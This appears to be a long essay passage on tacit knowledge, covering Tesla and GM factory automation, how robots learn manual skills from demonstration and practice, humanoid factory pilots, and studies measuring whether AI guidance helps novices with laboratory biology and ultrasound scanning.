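Tesla's worst early bottleneck was in Nevada, on the line that packed battery cells into modules. Outside suppliers had built important parts of the first two of the line's four zones, and Tesla had to take over and redesign those parts. In CBS News' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, stressed but "optimistic," predicts big increase*, Musk said that robots at Fremont had slowed production in some cases, and that the company had scrapped a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" because it did not work.

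Musk gave a more revealing example in *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). Tesla had built a robot with a vision system to place fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. The robot often failed to pick up the soft material or put it in the wrong place, which kept stopping the line, and the engineers who maintained it cost far more than workers placing the mats by hand would have. Tesla had automated the step without first checking whether the car needed the mats. After Musk asked what they were for, Tesla tested a car with them and one without, found no difference in the noise inside, and concluded that they were unnecessary.

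On 13 April 2018, Musk tweeted that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*). In its next letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) said it had temporarily cut back automation on parts of the battery module line, part of the system for moving materials and two steps of final assembly.

The main assembly line still relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars, and the lifters broke down too often. In June Tesla built another line under a large tent outside the factory, with a layout like that of its older assembly lines. Tesla reported about the same cost and quality on both lines.

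According to Tesla, the tent made only about 20% of the 5,031 cars in that last week of June, although it has become the usual symbol of people outperforming robots. The original line made the other 4,000 or so, well above its best week in April. Body welding, painting, and the assembly of motors and batteries also remained highly automated. Tesla's experience is therefore good evidence that it automated some steps badly, but not that it should have built the car mostly by hand.

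### Was automation really the cause?

Both companies also launched in a hurry. Musk told CBS that Tesla had put too much new technology into the Model 3 at once and should have introduced it in stages. Tesla's targets were so ambitious that a more conventional factory might also have missed them.

Poor product design made matters worse. Musk said on the same earnings call that Tesla could have made the Model 3 much easier to build. For example, every rear-wheel-drive car had an opening in its battery pack for a front motor it did not have, so Tesla had to cover the opening with a plate. GM reached a similar conclusion when it compared its Fairfax plant in Kansas with a more productive Ford plant near Atlanta. GM attributed 41% of the productivity gap to the design of the cars, and most of the rest to the way the plants were run. The front bumper of GM's car had about 100 parts, compared with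 ten for Ford's. Fairfax was the more automated plant, but GM concluded that the difference in automation did not explain the gap.

For GM, I think management explains more than automation does. NUMMI did so well with former Fremont workers that it is hard to blame GM's problems on a shortage of robots, or Hamtramck's problems on robots alone. But the other explanations overlap with the one about unrecorded know-how. A rushed launch gives workers no time to find out what goes wrong, a badly designed car gives them more problems to correct, and managers who ignore workers never hear about the corrections.

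Both companies later removed some of the machines, and production rose. This suggests that haste wasn't the only problem, since otherwise they could have kept all the machines and waited for them to improve. But Tesla kept most of its automation and still reached its target, about six months late, so for most steps the missing know-how delayed automation by months.

### Automation that lasted

Hamtramck itself provides some of the best counter-evidence. *On the Chevy Volt production line*, a Machine Design article about a return visit to the plant in the 2010s, describes driverless carriers as commonplace and several different models coming down the same line. GM had wanted both in 1986 but could not get them to work. According to Assembly Magazine, the plant is now called Factory Zero and makes electric vehicles, and GM has installed more than 50 collaborative robots there to work near people.

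Chinese factories have taken automation further. *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) reports that Xiaomi, a phone maker that now also makes cars, uses more than 700 robots at its Beijing car plant and completes a car every 76 seconds. That is about 47 cars an hour, fewer than GM had planned for Hamtramck, so speed is not the main difference between such a plant and earlier ones. Xiaomi also has a heavily automated phone factory that can make 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds if it never stops. Another highly automated plant, in Zhejiang province, can make 300,000 cars a year.

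The number of robots in a factory is a poor guide to how much work is left for people. Robots took over welding and painting early because a steel body is rigid and the same movements suit every car of a given model. Final assembly includes cables, hoses and trim, which bend and rarely lie in the same place twice. People still do much of this work, though robots that learn from examples may change that. People also maintain the machines and deal with the unexpected. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers, quoted in the same 2026 article, warned that people are often quicker to spot a problem on the line before it gets out of control.

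In 1990, Womack and colleagues expected the best carmakers to automate most of the remaining repetitive assembly work by the end of the century, so that almost everyone still working in their plants would be a skilled problem solver. In 2018, Tesla was still taking robots out of final assembly.

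## Teaching robots manual skill

Car plants still leave some handling work to people. To automate it, engineers now train robots on examples instead of programming every movement. The robots' progress directly tests whether machines can acquire the somatic tacit knowledge of a trained body.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could already match adults on intelligence tests and at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

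He gave an evolutionary explanation. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined large parts of the human brain for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it slowly and with effort. A task that feels easy may therefore take an enormous amount of computation that nobody notices.

Part of the paradox no longer holds, because computers now recognise objects and speech well, and robots can walk and do backflips. But robots still struggle to use their hands. The roboticist Benjie Holson has proposed 15 challenges for humanoid robots that any eight-year-old could manage, such as hanging up a shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off their own hands.

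The paradox also rests on selected comparisons. Industrial robots have long placed welds more consistently than people can, and many tasks are hard for both. A lack of records is another possible explanation for the pattern. People wrote down their arguments and calculations, but hardly anyone wrote down how to button a shirt, because readers could already do it. If that is the main reason, robots should improve quickly once somebody collects the missing examples. If Moravec's explanation matters more, robots may also need some equivalent of what evolution built into the brain and the hand.

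### From demonstration to practice

A robot usually starts learning a manual skill by copying a person. In teleoperation, someone steers the robot's arms from a distance, often by moving a matching pair of arms, while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. Engineers then give a neural network one moment from a recording, have it predict the next movement, and adjust it to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the person did (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*).

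Most of the leading systems are now vision-language-action models. Developers start from a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it knows what a coffee cup looks like before anyone demonstrates picking one up. They then train it to output movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the result as

π(A | I, ℓ, q)

where I stands for the camera images, ℓ for the instruction, q for the robot's own joint positions, and A for a short run of future movements. The expression gives the probability of each possible run of movements, given what the robot sees and what someone has told it to do. Predicting a run of movements instead of one at a time reduces the build-up of small errors.

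A robot that only imitates can do no better than its demonstrators, and a small mistake may put it in a position they never had to recover from. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence therefore had a robot practice as well. They first trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then on examples of one task. Next, the robot attempted the task, and an expert sometimes took over to correct a mistake. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

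A second network learned from these attempts to estimate how many steps the robot still needed to finish. The researchers could then score any stretch of movement:

advantage = steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected after

Suppose the robot is an estimated 400 steps from finishing, takes 50, and is then an estimated 320 steps away. Its advantage is 400 − 50 − 320 = 30, so it did better than expected. If it instead drops the cup during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 500, the advantage is −150. The researchers labelled movements as positive or negative according to whether their advantage passed a threshold. They trained the model on all of them, so it learned from its failures too, and asked the model for positive movements when the robot was working.

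On the harder tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and at least halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours, without anyone having to state a rule for handling a crumpled shirt.

Robots still need people's help when they practise. *BEE* (2026) explains that an error of a few millimetres at a critical moment can undo everything the robot has done so far, and that letting a real robot explore freely is impractical. Its method uses human corrections to find out which parts of a movement matter. If people always correct a plug's sideways position in the same way but vary its height as it approaches the socket, the robot should copy the sideways position and can experiment with the height. The builders of the TEA laser badly needed this kind of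 information, and experts correcting a robot can supply it without knowing that they have it.

### What a robot cannot feel

The arms that Amin and colleagues used for practice had three cameras and reported their own joint and gripper positions, but had no touch sensors. People who teleoperate robots often can't feel what the robot touches either. Potter says this makes it hard to record good examples of delicate work, and that only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for training.

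Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, thinks current plans for humanoids will fail because they leave out touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors of four kinds, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. The muscles and tendons also sense force.

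Brooks argues that the great successes of learning from data, in speech, images and text, depended on people first choosing the right form for the data. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. He thinks more recordings will not help if they leave out what guides a skilled hand. He also doubts that dexterity is a direct response to what the hand senses at each instant, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

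The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws from it. The woman lit the match, although she had learned the skill with touch and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. A robot without touch might manage many tasks slowly. Cameras can also replace touch for some work. Holson, a colleague of Brooks, notes that folding a towel needs little force and a precision of only one to three centimetres, and that the robot's cameras can show whether it is holding the cloth. Brooks's objection is stronger for jobs where the fingers block the view of the contact, or where an object starts to slip before the movement is visible.

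Some researchers are trying to record touch. Brooks describes a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that has a robot hand attached about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer's fingers drive the robot's fingers, which have touch sensors, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints.

### The 100,000-year data gap

People had already produced the training data for language models before anyone wanted to build one. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in Science Robotics, tried to measure how far behind robots were. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images behind a leading model. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar answer. Take 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at three-quarters of a word each, and someone who reads 240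 words a minute without stopping:

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 89,000 years

To learn manual skills, robots need video paired with the corresponding movement commands. The largest such dataset anyone had reported contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, collecting as much data as language models are trained on would take 100,000 years.

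Goldberg expects data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but used the figure to question how soon. The figure depends on collection never speeding up. If the total doubled annually, it would grow from one year of data to 100,000 in about 17 years. Generalist, an American robotics company, reported more than 500,000 hours in April 2026, or 57 years, which leaves about 11 doublings. Those hours came from devices that people wore, so they are not quite the data Goldberg was counting. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model.

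Robots can practise cheaply in simulation. Goldberg says simulation works well for robots that fly or walk but is unreliable for handling objects, because contact, friction and slight bending are hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Developers still use simulation as a supplement. Kadam and Parsa report that Nvidia trained its GR00T N1 model partly on 780,000 simulated examples, and that Qwen-VLA used 7.2 million.

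Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) points out that cars were useful before they could drive themselves, so millions of drivers produced data while going about their business. A robot arm needs some skill before anyone has a reason to use it. Goldberg proposes starting with a narrow job and using conventional engineering for the parts that geometry and physics already describe well. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has done this with parcel-sorting machines. They drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected 22 years' worth of data.

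### Filming people at work

Companies can also record people directly. Brooks cites a 2025 report that Tesla was moving away from teleoperation for its Optimus humanoid and instead having workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts or picked up objects. Figure, another American humanoid maker, announced it would train robots on first-person video of everyday tasks. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 used 20,000 hours of such video.

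This is a direct attempt to record tacit skill. A worker who cannot explain how she straightens a sleeve only has to do it many times in front of a camera. The recording would also include the kind of small corrections that GM's workers made without mentioning them.

Goldberg notes that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but that computers cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Using several cameras helps, but cameras don't measure how hard the worker is pressing. Video also doesn't show why someone rejected a part or decided to try again, which was most of what the Glasgow physicists learned from their Russian visitor.

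Generalist avoids part of the problem by recording people as they do ordinary tasks with wearable devices. The wearers can feel the objects they handle, so their movements reflect what they feel even if the recordings contain no touch data. Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026) says that the recorded movements are also faster and more fluid than teleoperated ones.

The best evidence that robots can learn from such records comes from comparing models trained with and without them. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that its robots had never seen. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. Figure ran the test itself, and the tasks need little fine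 touch, but the difference is too large to dismiss. It counts against the view that video teaches a robot almost nothing about handling objects.

### Results from larger datasets

Generalist has published the clearest figures on reliability. It trained GEN-1's base model entirely on data from people, then added about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | Success with no earlier training | GEN-0, late 2025 | GEN-1, April 2026 |
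|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist's GEN-1 model folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. It also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. A robot with a 99% success rate would do that about once in 70 million tries, so GEN-1 must be much more reliable than 99% on this task. A run of 200 boxes is weaker evidence, because a robot that succeeded 98.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of folding 200 in a row. Generalist chose which tasks to show, and it says that others it tried did not reach 99%.

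These results challenge Brooks's view, since putting a phone into its case takes more precision than folding a towel. They also suggest that general experience matters more than practice at the specific task, because all three columns cover the same tasks. In an earlier study, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, Generalist compared models on real robots without the evaluators knowing which was which, and found that more general training data raised success rates.

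A later model, GEN-1.5, needs even less instruction. According to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese report from 华尔街见闻, a researcher demonstrates a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, with a simple pair of grippers. The robot then attempts the task with the objects in new positions, without retraining. After learning to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, it did the same with a banana. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. Two people who share a trade pass on what Collins calls ostensive knowledge in much the same way, by showing.

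Other companies have concentrated on variety. In 2025 Physical Intelligence trained a model in about 100 homes, then had it clean homes that were not in its training data. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini Robotics model on thousands of hours of teleoperation, and the next version transferred skills between a two-armed workbench, a pair of industrial arms and a humanoid. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller ones, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). A person switching between such different tools would normally expect to be clumsy at first.

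In December 2026 the best model on RoboDojo-Sim, a standard benchmark run in simulation, succeeded only about 36% of the time, ahead of entries from Nvidia and OpenAI, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). Low scores in simulation may partly reflect the simulator's faults. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some models with nearly perfect scores on older benchmarks fail after small changes to the scene. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time at its own workbench but 56% of the time in an unfamiliar living room has learned particular jobs much better than general manual skill.

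Even 99% reliability may not be enough. At 12 seconds a box, a robot folds about 300 an hour and spoils three. If a person takes a minute to deal with each failure, one person can look after at most 20 robots. That could well be profitable in a packing room, but it would be unworkable on a car assembly line, where one stopped robot can hold up everything behind it.

### Ten thousand robots sharing their practice

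A human apprentice has to learn from his own hours at the bench, whereas a company can train one model on the experience of every robot it owns. For 10,000 robots that each work 20 hours a day, the total is

10,000 × 20 × 365 = 73 million hours a year

That is more than 8,300 years of continuous experience. At this rate a fleet would collect Goldberg's 100,000 years in 12.

Factories can already build robots by the thousands. The Chinese company AGIBOT has reported making 20,000 (O'Shei, *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, 2026). Its competitor UBTECH opened a plant in September 2026 where it intends to make more than 10,000 a year (Le Fil Robotique, *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes*, 2026).

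A fleet of 10,000 robots would produce far fewer than 73 million useful hours. O'Shei warns that the time a robot spends switched on includes operator interventions, resets and pauses to cool down. AGIBOT has proposed measuring a fleet by multiplying the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and by their output relative to a person's. If half of the 10,000 robots were active, each worked alone for eight hours a day, and each did half as much as a person, the fleet would do the equivalent of 20,000 human hours of work a day, compared with the 200,000 robot hours assumed in the calculation above.

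Repetition also makes the hours less valuable. Ambi's 22 years of data cover 100 million parcels, at about seven seconds each. Kadam and Parsa report that when Google researchers trained an early robot model on about 130,000 recorded attempts, they found that varied data helped more than extra data. A fleet that does one job in identical factories will mostly record tasks it can already do, and it will have fewer failures to learn from as it becomes more reliable.

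Improvement might also slow down as it did at the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, where defects halved with each tenfold increase in output. On that curve, 10,000 robots that pooled all their experience would make about a sixteenth as many errors as one that had practised alone for the same time, a large gain but far less than 10,000-fold. Robots could do better if developers sent them to unfamiliar places and gave them different jobs.

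Companies also have to turn experience into a better model. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the same cycle in every partner's project. The partner collects demonstrations, trains a model, tests it on the robot, and uses the failures to decide what to record next. One partner, Almond, spent four days on this before its robot could smooth the rough edges of parts for its own assembly. People take far longer to learn a trade, but smoothing the edges of one kind of part is only a small piece of a trade.

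### Humanoids in factories

Robot makers publish far more about demonstrations than about regular production work. Figure has published one of the fuller accounts of such work. It kept robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for 11 months in 2025, where they mainly loaded sheet-metal parts into a fixture for welding. By Figure's count, the robots worked more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

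These totals come to about 72 parts an hour, a little over half the target of three parts every 84 seconds (about 129 an hour), though the average may include time spent waiting for the line. Figure also aimed for no human interventions in a shift, but this was a target, not a count of actual interventions. A single robot working 20 hours a day, as the fleet calculation assumes, would have passed 1,250 hours in about nine weeks.

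By June 2026 BMW was expanding its humanoid tests at Spartanburg and in Leipzig (eWeek, *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI*, 2026). In August, Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reported that people still outpaced the humanoids in car plants. In October Audi announced a trial of humanoids that pick parts from bins and arrange them for the assembly line. The trial is a proof of concept in a production laboratory (Le Fil Robotique, *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles*, 2026). Hexagon, which makes a humanoid called Aeon, is trying to get beyond pilots and put 1,000 robots to work, its robotics president told Koetsier (*1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, 2026).

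Investors expect much more. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence was in talks that valued it at about $20 billion, although it had no revenue yet (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were a few years away. In September 2025 Brooks wrote that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away (both quoted in Scientific American). Results since then suggest his date is too late for jobs such as packing and loading, where robots already succeed nearly every time and mainly need to become faster and cheaper. He may still be right about work that depends on feeling what the fingers are doing.

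For now, robots without humanlike hands do far more of the work. Ambi's machines sorted more than 1,000 parcels for every part that Figure's humanoids loaded at Spartanburg. Actor, a partner of Physical Intelligence, has a wheel loader filling dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab. Neither machine needs fingers, and both can collect data while doing commercial work.

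## Beginners doing skilled work with AI guidance

Until robots are more dexterous, an AI can get physical work done by telling people what to do. If beginners could do skilled work as soon as an AI advised them, missing know-how wouldn't prevent the work or delay it much. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a task with AI than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Most uplift studies concern biology, because governments and AI companies worry that AI could help untrained people make a dangerous virus.

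### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest test so far, which the non-profit group Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

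The participants spent 39 four-hour sessions in a wet lab, where people handle living cells, liquids and chemicals. They worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic code, using low-risk materials. Before the trial, everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques. They were given goals without instructions and had to choose what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

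The table shows the share of each group that succeeded, with figures from the paper and a summary by Active Site. The three core tasks were cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
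| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main result, in the last row, compares four successes with AI to five without, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed it. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from the AI of mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

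Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing over several generations), the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its higher success rate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had already completed the earlier ones.

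Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense if much of what they lacked was what Collins calls ostensive knowledge, since healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users lost some faith in AI, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, but participants who uploaded more pictures or used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture.

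Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. Virologists were the least accurate, with 30% and 40%. Experts who no longer notice how much they know might well overestimate beginners in this way, but the survey included only 17 virologists, so they could have ranked last by chance.

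The internet-only group is at least as relevant to the argument about tacit knowledge as the group with AI. More than half of its members learned cell culture without a teacher. The organisers had expected far fewer to manage this, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and the visual assessment of cells from a mentor. Five people completed all the core tasks in at most 156 hours of laboratory time. Some beginners can therefore learn these skills from public sources and practice. The trial does not show that they could have carried out a whole project alone, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, and Active Site had divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them.

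### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Some commentators thought the trial confirmed that AI cannot supply tacit knowledge, and the DNA assembly task seemed to support them. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for the task, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people produced the right result, so most appeared to have known what to do but failed to carry it out in the lab.

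Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, gives a different explanation. Many people whose requests had counted as correct had asked for several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a combination that could not have worked, and four more used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who had made a workable choice, 12 (41%) succeeded.

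Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 would have failed even with an expert's manual skill. They needed to make a choice that anyone could work out from information Active Site had given them. That kind of problem is suited to a computer, but the models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better.

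By a rough calculation, if all 60 had made a workable choice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. The true figure would probably be lower, because the 29 who chose well may also have been more skilled at lab work, and Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate "could be as high as" 41%.

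The reanalysis weakens the case for tacit knowledge but doesn't refute it, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable choice still failed. Better advice on this choice would also have made a limited difference to the main result, because only 18% of the AI group succeeded at virus production. Unless that rate had also improved, at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks.

When a beginner fails, it is also hard to tell whether the cause was wrong advice or missing know-how. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often made errors in this task, and suggested that novices may lack the background to recognise a bad answer or ask a useful follow-up question. An experienced biologist given the same advice might have spotted the problem. A more accurate AI reduces the need for that kind of judgement, but does not teach it to the user.

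Repeating the trial with current models would settle more than further analysis of the old trial, but nobody seems to have published a repeat. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters who, after learning the 2025 results, expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The forecasters had not seen the reanalysis, which gives some reason to expect higher completion rates.

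The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026). Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, and warns that their results may understate what AI can do, because participants can be slow to learn to use it.

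### A smaller trial, and tests without a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar but much smaller study at Los Alamos. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. On the first try, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second try, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without.

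With groups this small, chance would produce a first-try gap at least that large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time. Staff also gave hints to people who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike. The observations are more useful than the counts. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. It had presumably learned what laboratory machines are generally like, but the volunteers needed to know about the one in front of them. The problem seemed to go away with o1, though some people complained that its answers were too long to use while working.

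AI makes a much bigger difference when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The equivalent figure for Active Site's laboratory tasks was 1.4.

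Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores for four of the question sets. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of those four, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

Some of the difference between 3.4 and 1.4 may come from poor use of the AI rather than from tacit knowledge, because people also failed to use good advice on computer tasks, which involve no manual work. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices who were using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. A better interface or more practice could therefore reduce some of the shortfall in the laboratory.

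AI's benefit on computer tasks had one exception, a long virology problem for which Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the most relevant research paper. Participants scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. If that result is right, much of AI's contribution to the other tasks was finding and explaining codified knowledge. But in this part of the study, the organisers accidentally left out some of the instructions and some models refused to help.

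### How hard are laboratory skills to learn?

SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that laboratory skill is a range of skills, most of them fairly easy to acquire, rather than the one large obstacle people treat it as. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. The paper argues that the simplest forms of misuse would need only the easier skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for protection.

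As evidence, they point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, including some in high school, enter the iGEM biological engineering competition each year. These figures show that ordinary people can learn the skills, but nearly all of those students had teachers, and the dispute is mainly about people without teachers.

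Abi Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues that the problem for beginners is the lack of a teacher. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching others and failing under supervision. Even moving a small amount of liquid with a pipette can take a student more than 50 attempts. The instruction "gently" means little to a person who has never damaged a sample, and someone working alone may not find out for weeks why their cultures keep dying. She also cites the failures of Aum Shinrikyo, but the sect was badly run, so its failures are a poor guide to what a capable beginner could do.

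A reader who had worked with DNA called this a slight exaggeration in a comment under the essay. In the reader's experience, most samples are sturdier than Olvera suggests, and basic coordination and first-year university chemistry are enough for most of the work.

Active Site's trial tested Olvera's own example. Participants had to measure a series of liquids to within 5% of the correct amount, and they did so badly at first that the organisers relaxed the standard for moving on to other tasks on the second day. By the end, 78% of the internet-only group had met the original standard. So pipetting was hard to begin with, as Olvera says, and most people learned it within weeks without a teacher, as Jia and colleagues say. (The liquid was a dye, which is more forgiving than the fragile molecules she has in mind.)

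The results of the later tasks fit her view better, since fewer than one in five people in either group managed DNA assembly or virus production. But the reanalysis found that many of the DNA assembly failures were not due to a lack of manual skill, and people had less time for the later tasks. I think that Jia and colleagues are right about the routine skills, but that the trial was too short to show how long a determined person would need to learn the harder ones.

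Olvera does not think the obstacle is permanent either. She expects automated laboratories to take over more and more of the work that now depends on experts' manual skill, and reports that even the most sceptical specialists she interviewed agreed. For now, she says, these systems need experts to calibrate them for each new kind of work. She and SecureBio therefore disagree mostly about how long the obstacle will last, and for which skills.

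### Scanning hearts and lungs

Ultrasound is the clearest example of AI guidance helping beginners do skilled manual work. To scan a heart, an operator presses a probe against the patient's chest and tilts, turns and slides it until the right cross-section appears. Small movements can spoil the picture, and sonographers train for a long time to learn how to move the probe.

Narang and colleagues studied eight nurses who had never used ultrasound (JAMA Cardiology, 2021). The nurses had an hour of teaching and did nine practice scans, then used AI software to take ten standard views of the heart in 240 patients. Cardiovascular Business reports that 98.8% of the scans were good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and to check for fluid around the heart. It reports that 92.5% were good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle.

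Lung scans gave a similar result. In *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025), nurses, medical assistants and respiratory therapists scanned 176 patients with AI guidance after standardised training. An expert also scanned each patient without AI. Five specialists who did not know who had made each scan judged 98.3% of the AI-guided scans to be of diagnostic quality, with no significant difference from the experts' scans.

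Neither study included beginners who had the same training but no AI, so the results do not show how much of the success was due to the software. Randomised trials help answer that question. The review *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports that in such trials, live guidance made novices faster at heart scans, improved their images, or both.

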